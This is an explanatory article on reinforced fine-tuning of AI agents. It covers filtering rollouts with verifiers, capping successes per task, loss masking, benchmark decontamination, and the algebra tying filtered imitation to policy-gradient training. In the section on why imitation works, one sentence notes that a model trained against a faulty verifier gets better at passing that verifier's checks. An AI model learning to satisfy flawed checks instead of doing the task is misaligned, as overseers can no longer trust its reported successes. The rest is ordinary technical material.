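# Reinforced fine-tuning of AI agents: filtering trajectories with reward models and verifiers

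## What is reinforced fine-tuning?

Reinforced fine-tuning (RFT) trains AI agents to imitate successful attempts at tasks. A language model attempts many tasks, an automatic check picks out the successful attempts, and developers then train a model on them. Researchers use RFT for agents that write software, work in a terminal or browse the web.

Suppose a coding agent gets eight tries at fixing one bug in an open-source project, each starting from the bug report and a fresh copy of the code. In each try, it searches for the faulty function, opens some files, makes an edit, and submits a patch. The developers run the project's tests on all eight patches, and two pass. They discard the other six runs and train the model on the full record of the two that worked, including every search and edit, so that it becomes more likely to act that way on the next bug. The full method does this with thousands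 of bugs.

### The agent and its record

An agent here is a language model with tools. The model only produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the commands in that text and returns the results to the model.

A task is an instruction plus a place to carry it out, such as a bug report and a code repository. At each step t, the agent receives an observation, $o_t$, such as the output of a command or the contents of a file, and responds with an action, $a_t$. The history, $h_t$, is everything the model can see when it chooses that action. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the record of that attempt from the instruction to the last action. The agent receives a terminal reward at the end, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is the only reward, so we can't tell from it which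 steps of a forty-step attempt mattered.

Real systems are more complicated than this notation. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to book restaurant tables on the live OpenTable website, which takes about 14 steps on average. Each action consists of a written thought, a browser command such as a click, and an explanation, but only the command reaches the browser. The first action also includes a plan. Keeping every page in the history is impractical because the code of a web page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the history contains only the agent's past actions and the current page.

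The model that chooses the actions is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. Given a history $h_t$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ to each possible next action $a_t$. The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers (usually billions) that determine those probabilities. The policy's success rate on a task, $p$, is the chance that one rollout solves it. Two successes in eight rollouts suggest that $p$ is about one quarter, though eight is a small sample.

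### What the training does

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data. It changes the model's parameters θ, either by updating all of them or by training a small added set. Successful runs affect the agent only by changing the probabilities of its outputs; they are not stored for it to look up later. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form. Developers assemble a fixed dataset of examples, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make each recorded output more probable given the preceding input.

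RFT is supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that a filter has selected. In the definition that Putta and colleagues give, methods of this family pool many attempts and use a verifier or a reward model to remove the poorer ones. What survives is a growing dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of good trajectories, and ordinary SFT on $\mathcal{D}$ follows. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

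Here N is the number of trajectories in $\mathcal{D}$, and T is the number of steps in the trajectory τ.

To compute the loss, we start with the trajectories in the accepted set. At each of a trajectory's T steps, we find the probability that the current model gives to the recorded action, given the history at that point. We add up the logarithms of these probabilities for each trajectory, average the totals over the dataset, and negate the result.

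Suppose an accepted run has three steps, and the model gives the recorded actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the steps contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss. Nearly all of the loss comes from the last action, which was part of a successful run but which the model would almost never choose again, so training can reduce the loss most by making that action more likely. Each action is a string of tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Observations enter the loss only as context, through $h_t$, so the model learns to write the command but not to predict what the terminal prints in reply.

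The formula doesn't include the reward, which is used only beforehand to select the trajectories in $\mathcal{D}$. Every step of a clumsy success therefore counts as much as every step of an elegant one. The formula also lacks the penalty that reinforcement learning for language models often subtracts to keep the model close to the original. In RFT, as Putta and colleagues note, only the limit on the number of training rounds restrains this drift.

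The filter can be a verifier or a reward model. A verifier accepts or rejects each run. It can be a test suite, a comparison with a known answer, or a language model acting as judge. For the restaurant bookings, Putta's team gave GPT-4-V, an OpenAI model that can read images, a screenshot of the final page and a condensed record of the run, and had it check the date and time, the party size, the user's details and whether the agent had completed the reservation. A reward model is a network trained to produce a numerical score. In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one for maths word problems by sampling 100 solutions to each training question, labelling each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and training a model to predict the label. They used it to choose among finished answers, not to select training data. To filter runs by score, developers have to choose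 a cut-off. With a 0/1 reward the choice doesn't matter, because any cut-off between 0 and 1 keeps the same runs.

### Three choices

Every version of RFT settles who generates the runs, what the filter accepts, and whether the process repeats.

The runs can come from the model being trained or from a teacher, usually a stronger model. In *ActICL* (2026), which trains agents to gather context with tools before they answer a question, each model generates its own attempts and learns from about 4,000 that pass the filter. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on agents for very long tasks, uses a teacher. It had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, kept the 40,820 runs that passed, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on them. Both count as RFT, although "learning from one's own successes" describes only *ActICL*.

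*Marathoner* accepts a run if its result passes every unit test in the task's verifier, and applies no other filter. *ActICL* requires a fully correct answer, valid tool calls, and compliance with the run's resource rules. A stricter filter leaves fewer runs to learn from, while a looser one lets through more false positives, which are bad runs that pass the filter.

The process can stop after one pass or repeat, with the improved policy generating the next batch of runs. *Aviary* (2024), which presents a collection of training environments for scientific tasks, first trained a small model on 2,841 valid trajectories, with help from a larger model because the small one initially solved too few tasks to learn from. It then ran eight more rounds of training on trajectories that the small model produced as it improved.

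### From board games to agents

The loop is older than language-model agents. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A slow tree search, the expert, finds strong moves, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the next search. This method gets better data by searching ahead and doesn't filter for success.

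Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, cited expert iteration as an inspiration and replaced its search with a filter. A language model writes out its reasoning on each question, and the reasoning is added to the next training set only if it ends in the correct answer. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, called a single round of this "rejection-sampling fine-tuning". They sampled up to 100 solutions to each maths question, kept the correct ones, and dropped any that repeated another solution's equations.

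Gulcehre and colleagues (2023) introduced reinforced self-training (ReST), which uses graded rewards and a cut-off that rises from one training step to the next. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) simplified it to accept-or-reject rewards in *Beyond Human Data* and called the result ReST-EM. Each round of ReST-EM samples from the latest model but restarts training from the original one, which limits how far the model can drift.

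All of the language-model work in that line dealt with single outputs, such as a solution, a program or a translation. For agents, the procedure is the same, but the output is a whole trajectory. Putta and colleagues applied it to web agents in August 2024. They used it mostly as a baseline for their own method, but one round on 600 successful bookings raised the agent's success rate from 18.6% to 67.2%. *Aviary* also applied it to agents that December.

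### Names that mislead

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, reinforced self-training and expert iteration are closely related, and authors often treat them as variants of one method. Singh and colleagues fit all three into one mathematical framework. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) describe STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as supervised fine-tuning with the negative examples removed.

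Filtered behaviour cloning belongs to the same family. Behaviour cloning, a term common in robotics, means training a model to imitate recorded actions. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses the filtered version as a baseline. A robot-control model attempts a task 30 times in simulation, a success detector selects the successful episodes, and the model then undergoes supervised fine-tuning on them.

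"Reinforcement fine-tuning" is a different method that shares the abbreviation RFT. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to its customer service for training models, describes a loop in which the platform samples several responses to each prompt, a grader scores them, and policy-gradient updates adjust the model. These updates raise the probability of high-scoring responses and lower that of low-scoring ones, whereas filtering only leaves the bad runs out. Microsoft describes the same cycle for its Azure service. OpenAI is now closing its platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

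The name is most confusing in the case of ReFT, which Luong and colleagues spell out as "Reinforced Fine-Tuning", the same name that Agent Q uses for the filtering method. ReFT begins with a short stage of SFT and then switches to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Luong and colleagues also ran filter-and-imitate baselines, which they call self-training. Their online self-training baseline samples solutions during training and keeps only the correct ones. Unlike ReFT, it makes no use of wrong answers and has no dedicated mechanism against drift from the initial model.

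Some authors use the term more broadly. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of training methods for reasoning, uses "reinforced fine-tuning" as a heading for the policy-gradient algorithms PPO and GRPO, DPO-style preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse outputs), and STaR. Readers who see "RFT" in a paper therefore need to check the training step to know which method it means. A method is RFT in Agent Q's sense if it trains only on accepted runs and uses the ordinary supervised loss.

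### Current use

The method is still standard for agents. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a standard method for training LLM agents" and proposes a refinement. Its filter for software tasks requires the patch to pass the tests, as in the bug example. *SWE-Prime* (2026), a paper on choosing better training data for coding agents, uses SFT on all 32,161 successful trajectories as one baseline for its new selection method and attributes that practice to several earlier works.

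*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (October 2026) uses RFT with a more demanding check. The agent has to write a program that reproduces an existing scientific workflow, and a run enters the training set only if the program also behaves like the original on hidden inputs. As in Agent Q two years earlier, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions given their histories.

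## How are rollouts turned into a training set?

The filter determines which runs are good enough to imitate. Developers still have to decide which tasks the agent attempts and how often, which accepted runs to keep, and which tokens in those runs the model learns to produce. These decisions matter because successful runs come disproportionately from tasks the agent already does well.

### The procedure

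One round of RFT takes seven steps, and an eighth step repeats the process. In this outline, k is the number of rollouts per task, and c is the maximum number of rollouts one task can contribute to the training set.

```
Start with a policy π, a pool of tasks, a verifier V and an empty dataset D.

1. CHOOSE   Pick a set of tasks. Drop any that overlap with the test benchmark.
2. SAMPLE   For each task x, run the agent k times from a fresh start.
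3. SCORE    Give each run τ a reward r = V(x, τ).
4. FILTER   Keep the runs with r = 1 (or with r above a cut-off).
5. SELECT   Remove duplicates and over-long runs. Keep at most c runs per task.
6. MASK     Mark each token 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it did not.
7. TRAIN    Add the runs to D. Fine-tune π on the tokens in D marked 1.
8. REPEAT   Optionally, go back to step 1 with the new π.
```

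*Marathoner* follows a plain version of this procedure, using a teacher for step 2. Its 53,000 coding tasks consist of 50,000 single tasks and 3,000 chains that each join five tasks into one. The teacher produced 14,159 passing runs in the Claude Code harness, 13,583 in Codex and 13,078 in OpenClaw. If each task got one attempt per harness, about 26% of the runs passed. Training used all 40,820 passing runs for five epochs.

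Using several harnesses is meant to keep the student from learning the quirks of a single one. When the developers added them to a basic version of their pipeline, the final model's score rose from 22.7 to 24.1 on FrontierSWE and from 51.3 to 53.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Those benchmarks have only 17 and 89 tasks, so the gains are small in absolute terms.

Under the pass-everything rule, a chained run succeeds only if all five parts do, so a model with an independent 50% chance on each part would pass about 3% of the chains. A plain filter therefore disproportionately removes the long tasks that the developers most wanted the student to learn from.

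### Four tasks, eight tries each

Suppose an agent attempts each of four tasks eight times, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The expected number of successes on each task is the number of attempts times the success rate, which gives 7.2, 4, 0.8 and 0, or 12 in all. If the developers keep every success, the easiest task supplies 60% of the training set, although the agent needs the least help with it.

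Now suppose they keep at most one run per task. A task contributes a run if at least one of its eight attempts succeeds, which has probability

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

| Task | Success rate | Expected successes | Share if all are kept | Chance of at least one success | Share if one is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 7.2 | 60% | over 99.9% | 39% |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 33% | 99.6% | 39% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7% | 57% | 22% |
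| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cap more than triples task C's share but shrinks the training set from 12 runs to about 2.6 on average. A cap of two is a compromise that leaves about 4.7 runs, with shares of 42%, 42% and 16%.

No cap helps with task D, because all eight rollouts failed and there is nothing to keep. The task may still be solvable, since a task with a 5% success rate fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

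### How many tries each task gets

Dividing the 32 rollouts in the example unevenly among the tasks would make better use of them. Two tries at task A, seven at B and 23 at C would give each task at least a 91% chance of producing a success. But developers don't know the success rates in advance and have to estimate them from early runs.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCUA*, turned this idea into a rule for an agent that operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They set a rising list of budgets, $k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_n$, and a falling list of success-rate thresholds, $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 > \dots > \lambda_n$. A task gets the first budget at which its observed success rate, SR, reaches the matching threshold:

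$$K^* = k_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \min\{\,i : \mathrm{SR}(k_i) \ge \lambda_i\,\}$$

Suppose the budgets are 8, 16 and 64 runs and the thresholds are 75%, 50% and 5%. If the observed rates match the true ones, task A stops after 8 runs, task B after 16 and task C after 64. The formula doesn't cover task D, which misses every threshold. The purpose is to run tasks the agent has mastered fewer times than those where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

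Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, instead budgeted many rollouts for every task. They had GPT-5 generate 555 machine-learning problems, each with a working baseline program for an agent to improve, and aimed for 256 GPT-5 rollouts on each. Time-outs and crashes kept many tasks below that target, and they collected about 34,000 rollouts, or roughly 61 per task. GPT-5 beat the baseline consistently on 175 tasks and some of the time on 185. Even with this many rollouts, it never beat the baseline on the other 195 tasks (35%), including 72 where it produced no valid solution and 123 where its valid solutions were no better than the baseline.

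Developers can also use a few trial runs to choose which tasks to train on. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a project on AI for robots, calls a task easy if every sampled answer is correct, hard if none is, and uncertain otherwise. It trains on the uncertain tasks and a limited share of the easy ones. With only eight samples, the labels are noisy. Task A would be labeled easy 43% of the time and uncertain otherwise, and task C would be labeled hard 43% of the time.

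Some tasks are too easy to be worth any rollouts. In *VSearcher*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about images by searching the web. Before sampling, they removed questions that a weaker model could answer directly, because a run on such a question usually contains no tool use to learn from. They also removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, questions with uninformative pictures such as a well-known flag, and questions that gave away their own answer. A teacher model, Gemini-3-Pro-Thinking, attempted the rest, and 1,308 correct runs went into training. This dataset is small by current standards, but it was meant only to teach the model basic search skills before reinforcement learning.

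### Keeping the test out

The benchmark used to evaluate the finished agent shouldn't share tasks with the training set. If it does, a high score may reflect memorization rather than skill. The risk is higher when a language model writes the training tasks, because that model may have been trained on the benchmark and may reproduce parts of it.

Xue and colleagues checked for overlap with the benchmark in three ways. They used a language model to look for instructions that meant the same as a benchmark instruction. In certain domains, they removed tasks whose applications started in the same configuration as a benchmark task. They also checked that the success conditions and answer files didn't overlap with the benchmark's scoring scripts. The last two checks can catch a copied task even if it has been reworded.

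Cai and colleagues instead measured the overlap and found that their task names and descriptions shared no eight-word sequence with either of the two benchmarks they checked. They then compared descriptions using an embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Six of the 555 tasks scored above 0.6 in similarity to some benchmark task, and none scored above 0.7. Those six tasks supplied less than 0.9% of the training runs. Comparing descriptions is weaker than the EvoCUA checks because it could miss two differently described tasks that rely on the same data.

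Another option is to clean the benchmark instead of the training set. *VSearcher* builds its own test with the same question generator that produced its training data, and excludes every starting topic used in training.

### Which successes to keep

Some projects require a run to pass several checks in sequence before it counts as a success. *OffSeeker* (2026), a research assistant that searches the web, used proprietary models to generate its runs, then checked them for tool errors, correct format, a correct answer and overall quality as judged by a language model. About 33,000 runs remained. Even after strict checks, developers may have many accepted runs for one task and only one for another.

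*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) tested caps on the number of successes kept per task. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 real bug reports and feature requests from 11 Python projects, with tests that can check a fix. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model attempted each of 230 tasks 30 times, and its 172 successes came from only 36 tasks. The researchers trained the model on versions of this set with different caps. When a task had more successes than the cap allowed, they kept those that took the fewest turns. They tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues.

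| Cap per task | Runs in the training set | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| No cap | 172 | 9.3% |

The researchers chose a cap of two. The evidence for that number is weak, because the gap between 9.7% and 9.3% is about one issue in 300, and a cap of three did worse than either two or no cap for no obvious reason. The experiment does suggest that 62 runs spread more evenly across tasks can be as useful as 172 runs concentrated on easy ones, and training on the smaller set takes less time.

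Caps can also remove useful data when successful runs are scarce. The same researchers collected 491 successful runs from stronger models on 294 tasks. Training on all 491 gave a better final result than training on one run per task, and they attributed the difference to the larger number of runs.

Filtering also changes the mix of projects, and capping the number of runs per task only partly corrects this. The data library pandas accounts for nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks but only 70 of the 491 successful runs, or 14%, while moto accounts for 155, or 32%. Keeping one successful run per task raises pandas to 21% and lowers moto to 24%.

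Removing duplicates serves the same purpose as a cap. For maths problems, Yuan and colleagues could drop solutions that repeated the same equations. But two agent runs are rarely identical, because one extra command makes them different. Agent projects therefore often treat all successes on one task as near-duplicates and choose among them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, made this choice the middle one of three rules. Their agent answers questions by searching the web, and its training alternates between reinforcement learning and RFT. In each iteration, the agent practises on 8,000 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 128,000 runs in all. Three rules then reduce these runs to a training set:

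1. Keep the runs with a reward of at least 0.7. The reward is half for correct format and half for a correct answer, so its only possible values are 0, 0.5 and 1. The cut-off therefore admits only runs that got both right.
2. For each question, keep only the run with the most tool calls.
3. Combine the survivors with those of earlier iterations, and keep the 2,000 runs with the most tool calls.

The team uses the third rule to keep the set small. When they dropped it and trained on 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 runs, the agent's average accuracy on familiar types of question stayed between 75.2% and 75.6%. Before the test, each model also went through the same reinforcement learning, which may have evened out differences between them. In a separate comparison with the number of runs fixed at 2,000, the team found that all three rules helped.

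The preference for many tool calls is the reverse of SWE-Gym's preference for few turns, but both can make sense. A search agent that answers after one query may have guessed or relied on memory, whereas a coding agent that fixes a bug in few turns has probably worked efficiently. The choice can shape the agent's habits. The search agent made more tool calls with each iteration, as expected from training on the runs with the most calls, although the reinforcement learning in between may also have contributed.

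Xue and colleagues found that their computer-use agent stopped too early when the training set had too many examples of declaring success, and failed to stop when it had too few.

### Runs that are too long

Training software limits the length of each example, and agents' trajectories often exceed that limit. *SWE-smith* (2025), which generates artificial bugs to train on, used a limit of 32,768 tokens, as did SWE-Gym. *Marathoner*, whose teacher model often worked for hours on one task, needed a limit of about 256,000 tokens.

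Developers can discard a run that is too long or cut off its end. Discarding it loses a successful example, probably from one of the harder tasks. Cutting it keeps the earlier steps but removes the last ones, where the agent tests and submits its work, so the training set has fewer examples of those steps.

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, leaving out shortened runs mattered more than raising the token limit. About 35% of their runs exceeded 32,768 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on complete runs did better than one trained on both complete and shortened runs, despite having fewer examples. They also compared limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens on 13 benchmark tasks. Seven scores were identical, and each limit gave the higher score on three of the other six.

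The same team tested the filter itself. One version kept only runs that beat the baseline. Another scored each run against other attempts at the same task,

$$z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where s is the run's score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for that task. Dropping runs with a low z keeps the best attempts at every task, even a task where no attempt beat the baseline. Keeping only runs that beat the baseline came first or tied for first on 8 of the 13 benchmark tasks. Two of those eight results were perfect accuracy on the image-recognition tests CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which is better than ordinary training achieves and may point to a flaw in the scoring.

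### Which tokens count

A loss mask keeps the training algorithm from counting text that the harness inserted into the record. Each token j gets a mark $m_j$, which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if it came from outside. The loss used in *EvolveSearch* is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_j m_j}\sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where x is the question, $y_j$ is the j-th token of the run and $y_{<j}$ is everything before it. Tokens with a mark of 0 drop out of both sums but remain in $y_{<j}$ as context.

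Masked text can be a large share of the data. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) uses 50,000 terminal runs containing 710 million tokens, about 45% of them in observations. Without a mask, nearly half of the loss terms would train the model to predict terminal output.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that masking errors are easy to make and hard to notice. It recommends building the mask piece by piece during the rollout rather than reconstructing it afterwards. It also recommends automatic checks that the mask is the same length as the rollout, contains only zeros and ones, and leaves at least one token to train on.

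RFT usually masks observations, but *Don't Mask the Environment* argues for training on them. A model that learns to predict a terminal's response may gain a better sense of what its commands do. The experiments fine-tune two models on identical runs with different masks, then give both the same reinforcement learning to test how the mask affects their exploration.

Masks can also cover parts of the model's own output. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sampled 10 runs per task and kept 6,548 that passed the tests, but masked the turns where the model wrote a badly formatted command. One training pass over this data raised the model's success rate from about 11% to about 20% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues. Slinko and colleagues mask steps that a critic model judges to be mistakes.

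Xue and colleagues use a judge model to mask redundant steps in successful runs. They report that agents trained without this masking developed bad habits, such as endlessly clicking the same spot. Some of their tasks are impossible by design, and the right response is to say so. From successful runs on these tasks, they keep only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure.

The loss is computed per token, so a task's share of the training signal can differ from its share of the runs. In the four-task example with one run per task, task C supplies 22% of the runs. If its successful runs contain three times as many unmasked tokens as those on A and B, it supplies about 46% of the unmasked tokens.

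### One run, many examples

The simplest way to train on a run is to treat the whole record as one example. This only works if the record matches the model's input at each step, and many agents are given a shortened history. In *EvoCUA*, the model gets full detail, including screenshots, for only the five most recent steps, and a brief text version of everything earlier. A training example with every screenshot from a long run would give the model an input it never receives in use. Xue's team therefore split their initial training runs into single-step examples. Each contains the shortened history as it stood at that step, and the loss is computed only on that step's reasoning and action.

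Splitting a run into several examples makes the loss mask more important. If developers cut a 40-step run into 40 examples that each repeat the full history, the first action would count 40 times and the last only once unless the repeated part is masked. *ActICL* avoids this by applying the loss only to newly generated tokens, which excludes replayed history, prompts, images and tool outputs.

Splitting a run into one example per step also means more text to process. If a run has 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each, it is 40,000 tokens long as a single example. Split into 40 examples that each include the full history, it comes to 820,000 tokens. If each example includes only the current step and the five before it, the total is 225,000.

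This makes training set sizes hard to compare. Xue and colleagues report training on up to a million "samples" but describe their pool of successful runs as tens of thousands, so the samples are probably single steps. *Marathoner*'s training set, by contrast, contains 40,820 complete runs.

### Pooling and repeating

A project that runs several rounds has to decide what to do with old data and which model to start each round from. After each round, *EvolveSearch* adds the new runs to a common pool and applies its third rule to the whole pool. It then trains on the result starting from the original base model, as ReST-EM does.

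Xue and colleagues tried both continuing and restarting with a 72-billion-parameter model. The first round used 20,000 samples and raised the model's success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, by 2.6 percentage points. The second continued from that model with 226,000 samples, about 11 times as many, and brought the total gain to 6.8 points. For the third, they returned to the base model and trained it on a million samples from all three rounds, about four times as many as in the second, for a total gain of 8.1 points. The third round added 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the second, but the rounds also differed in starting point and data quality, so it's unclear how much of this slowdown comes from the amount of data alone.

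Xue and colleagues mixed general training data into these sets so that the agent wouldn't lose its other abilities. But the finished 32-billion-parameter agent scored 68.1 on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 78.1 for the model it started from. They attribute the drop to the general data, which they had prepared for a different model and which lacked the long written reasoning that this one normally produces.

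### What the rollouts cost

None of these projects reports the costs of rollouts and training side by side, but several give partial figures. According to SWE-Gym, one attempt at a software task by a leading model in 2024 usually cost $1 or more. The project collected 491 successful runs and 5,557 failures, so at $1 per attempt, each run it kept would have cost about $12. The paper gives the computing budget as the main reason for stopping at 491.

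The reported average lengths imply that all the runs together came to about 105 million tokens, including about 9 million from successful runs. Training went over those 9 million tokens at most five times. Token counts are only a rough guide to compute, because the models that generated the runs were different from the ones being trained.

Running the environment also takes computing resources. In *ML-AutoResearch*, the agent's actions include training models, so each rollout needs its own GPU while it runs. For *EvoCUA*, Xue and colleagues built a system that can run more than 100,000 simulated computers at once.

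## Why does imitating successful runs improve a policy?

Training a model on its own successful runs can improve it, even though it could already produce every one of them, because filtering changes the proportion of successes. If a quarter of a model's runs succeed, the filter keeps only that quarter as training data, and fine-tuning shifts the model's behaviour towards the successful runs. A few lines of algebra show how far it shifts and on which tasks. A run counts as successful if the filter accepts it, so with a faulty verifier the model gets better at passing that verifier's checks.

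### The filtered distribution

Take a single task, and let $P_{\text{old}}(\tau)$ be the probability that the old policy produces the run τ. This is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the observations. Training can change only the policy's part. With a reward r(τ) of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the success rate is the total probability of the successful runs:

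$$p = \sum_\tau P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, r(\tau)$$

Discarding the failures leaves runs whose probabilities add up to p. Dividing by p makes them add up to 1 again, so the accepted runs follow the distribution

$$q(\tau) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, r(\tau)}{p}$$

If p is one quarter, every successful run becomes four times as likely and every failed run gets probability zero. The successful runs keep their relative proportions, so if the old policy produced a clumsy fix three times as often as an elegant one, q does too.

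The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: it is the average, over draws from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For every accepted run that ratio is 1/p, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P_{\text{old}}) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{q(\tau)}{P_{\text{old}}(\tau)} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

This comes to 0.11 for a task with a success rate of 90%, 1.39 at 25% and 4.61 at 1%. Filtering changes the distribution of runs little on tasks the agent has nearly mastered and a lot on tasks it rarely solves. Apart from a constant, the RFT loss on a large set of accepted runs equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P_\theta)$, the divergence of q from the new policy, so training moves the new policy towards q.

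### The first step follows the policy gradient

The quantity that developers want to raise is the new policy's success rate, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau)$. Its gradient, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest. Because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, r(\tau)\, \nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)$$

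At the start of training the new policy is still the old one, so $P_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau)$ equals $p\,q(\tau)$. Writing $\mathbb{E}_q$ for the average over runs drawn from q gives

$$\nabla J = p\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\big] = -\,p\,\nabla L$$

A training step moves the parameters along −∇L, so the first RFT step points in the same direction as a policy-gradient step and differs only in length. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives the finite-sample version of this result for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm from 1992. With 0/1 rewards, REINFORCE and supervised training both give failed runs zero weight, and if $N_+$ of N rollouts succeed, the REINFORCE step equals the supervised step multiplied by $N_+/N$.

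RFT matches REINFORCE exactly only for the first step. Once the policy has changed, REINFORCE would collect new runs, while RFT keeps fitting the old ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats REINFORCE as the special case that resamples after every step. On this view, the old runs remain valid because they define a fixed target, q, that the later steps approach. Reusing runs suits agents, whose rollouts often take much more time or compute than extra training steps.

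The match also requires on-policy data. Suppose a teacher generates the runs with probabilities $P_T(\tau)$. Averaging over the teacher's successes is equivalent, up to a scale factor, to averaging over the student's successes with each run weighted by $P_T(\tau)/P_\theta(\tau)$. This weight is very large for runs that the teacher produces often and the student almost never does. Training still moves the student towards successful behaviour, but it no longer follows the student's policy gradient.

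### How selection changes the objective

When an agent trains on many tasks, the rule for which successful runs to keep determines what the training maximises. Suppose the agent attempts each task x k times, with success rate $p_x$. If the developers keep every success, the expected sum of the gradients is $k\sum_x \nabla p_x$. Training then raises the sum of the success rates, so a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every task.

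Now suppose they keep one randomly chosen success per task. If a task has any successes, the chosen run is a draw from q, and the average gradient over such draws is $\nabla p_x / p_x$, which is the gradient of $\log p_x$. If all k attempts fail, the task contributes nothing. The expected gradient is therefore

$$\sum_x \big[1-(1-p_x)^k\big]\,\nabla\log p_x \;=\; \sum_x \frac{1-(1-p_x)^k}{p_x}\,\nabla p_x$$

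With eight attempts per task, the fraction in front of $\nabla p_x$ is 1.1 at a success rate of 0.9, 2.0 at 0.5 and 5.7 at 0.1, and it approaches 8 as the success rate approaches zero. Harder tasks get more weight because of the logarithm. Raising the success rate from 1% to 2% increases $\log p_x$ as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

Averaging the gradients of all the successes on a task has the same expected effect as picking one at random, with less noise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the function of p that this averaging maximises:

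$$h_k(p) = \log p + \Big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k\Big) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^j}{j}$$

The middle term is constant and the last one shrinks as k grows, so more rollouts bring the objective closer to log p. Sampling until a fixed number of runs succeed would give log p exactly, but would never stop on an unsolvable task. The result also depends on choosing at random which successes to keep. Keeping the shortest ones, as SWE-Gym does, or preferring those with many tool calls, as EvolveSearch does, adds a further bias towards runs of that kind.

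A task's share of the accepted runs can overstate its influence on training. In the four-task example, the easiest task supplied 60% of the accepted runs when the developers kept them all. If we make the simplifying assumption that training can only shift each task's odds of success, the gradient from a task's accepted runs is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the task's success rate. The easiest task then accounts for 21% of the total, the same as the task with a 10% success rate. Most successes on a nearly mastered task repeat what the model would have done anyway, and their gradients largely cancel.

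Researchers disagree about whether log p is the better objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for it by analogy with supervised learning, which maximises the log-probability of the right answer. Its algorithm averages over successes in this way and outperformed algorithms with other weightings in all the settings tested. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. A model flexible enough to solve every task with certainty would reach the same optimum under any of these objectives. The weighting can still matter before the model reaches that optimum, and agent training usually stops well before then. It can also matter if the model can't master every task at once.

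### A floor under the success rate

The gradient argument covers only the first step. To cover the rest, Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply a known bound from reinforcement learning. It starts by writing the new success rate as an average over the old policy's runs:

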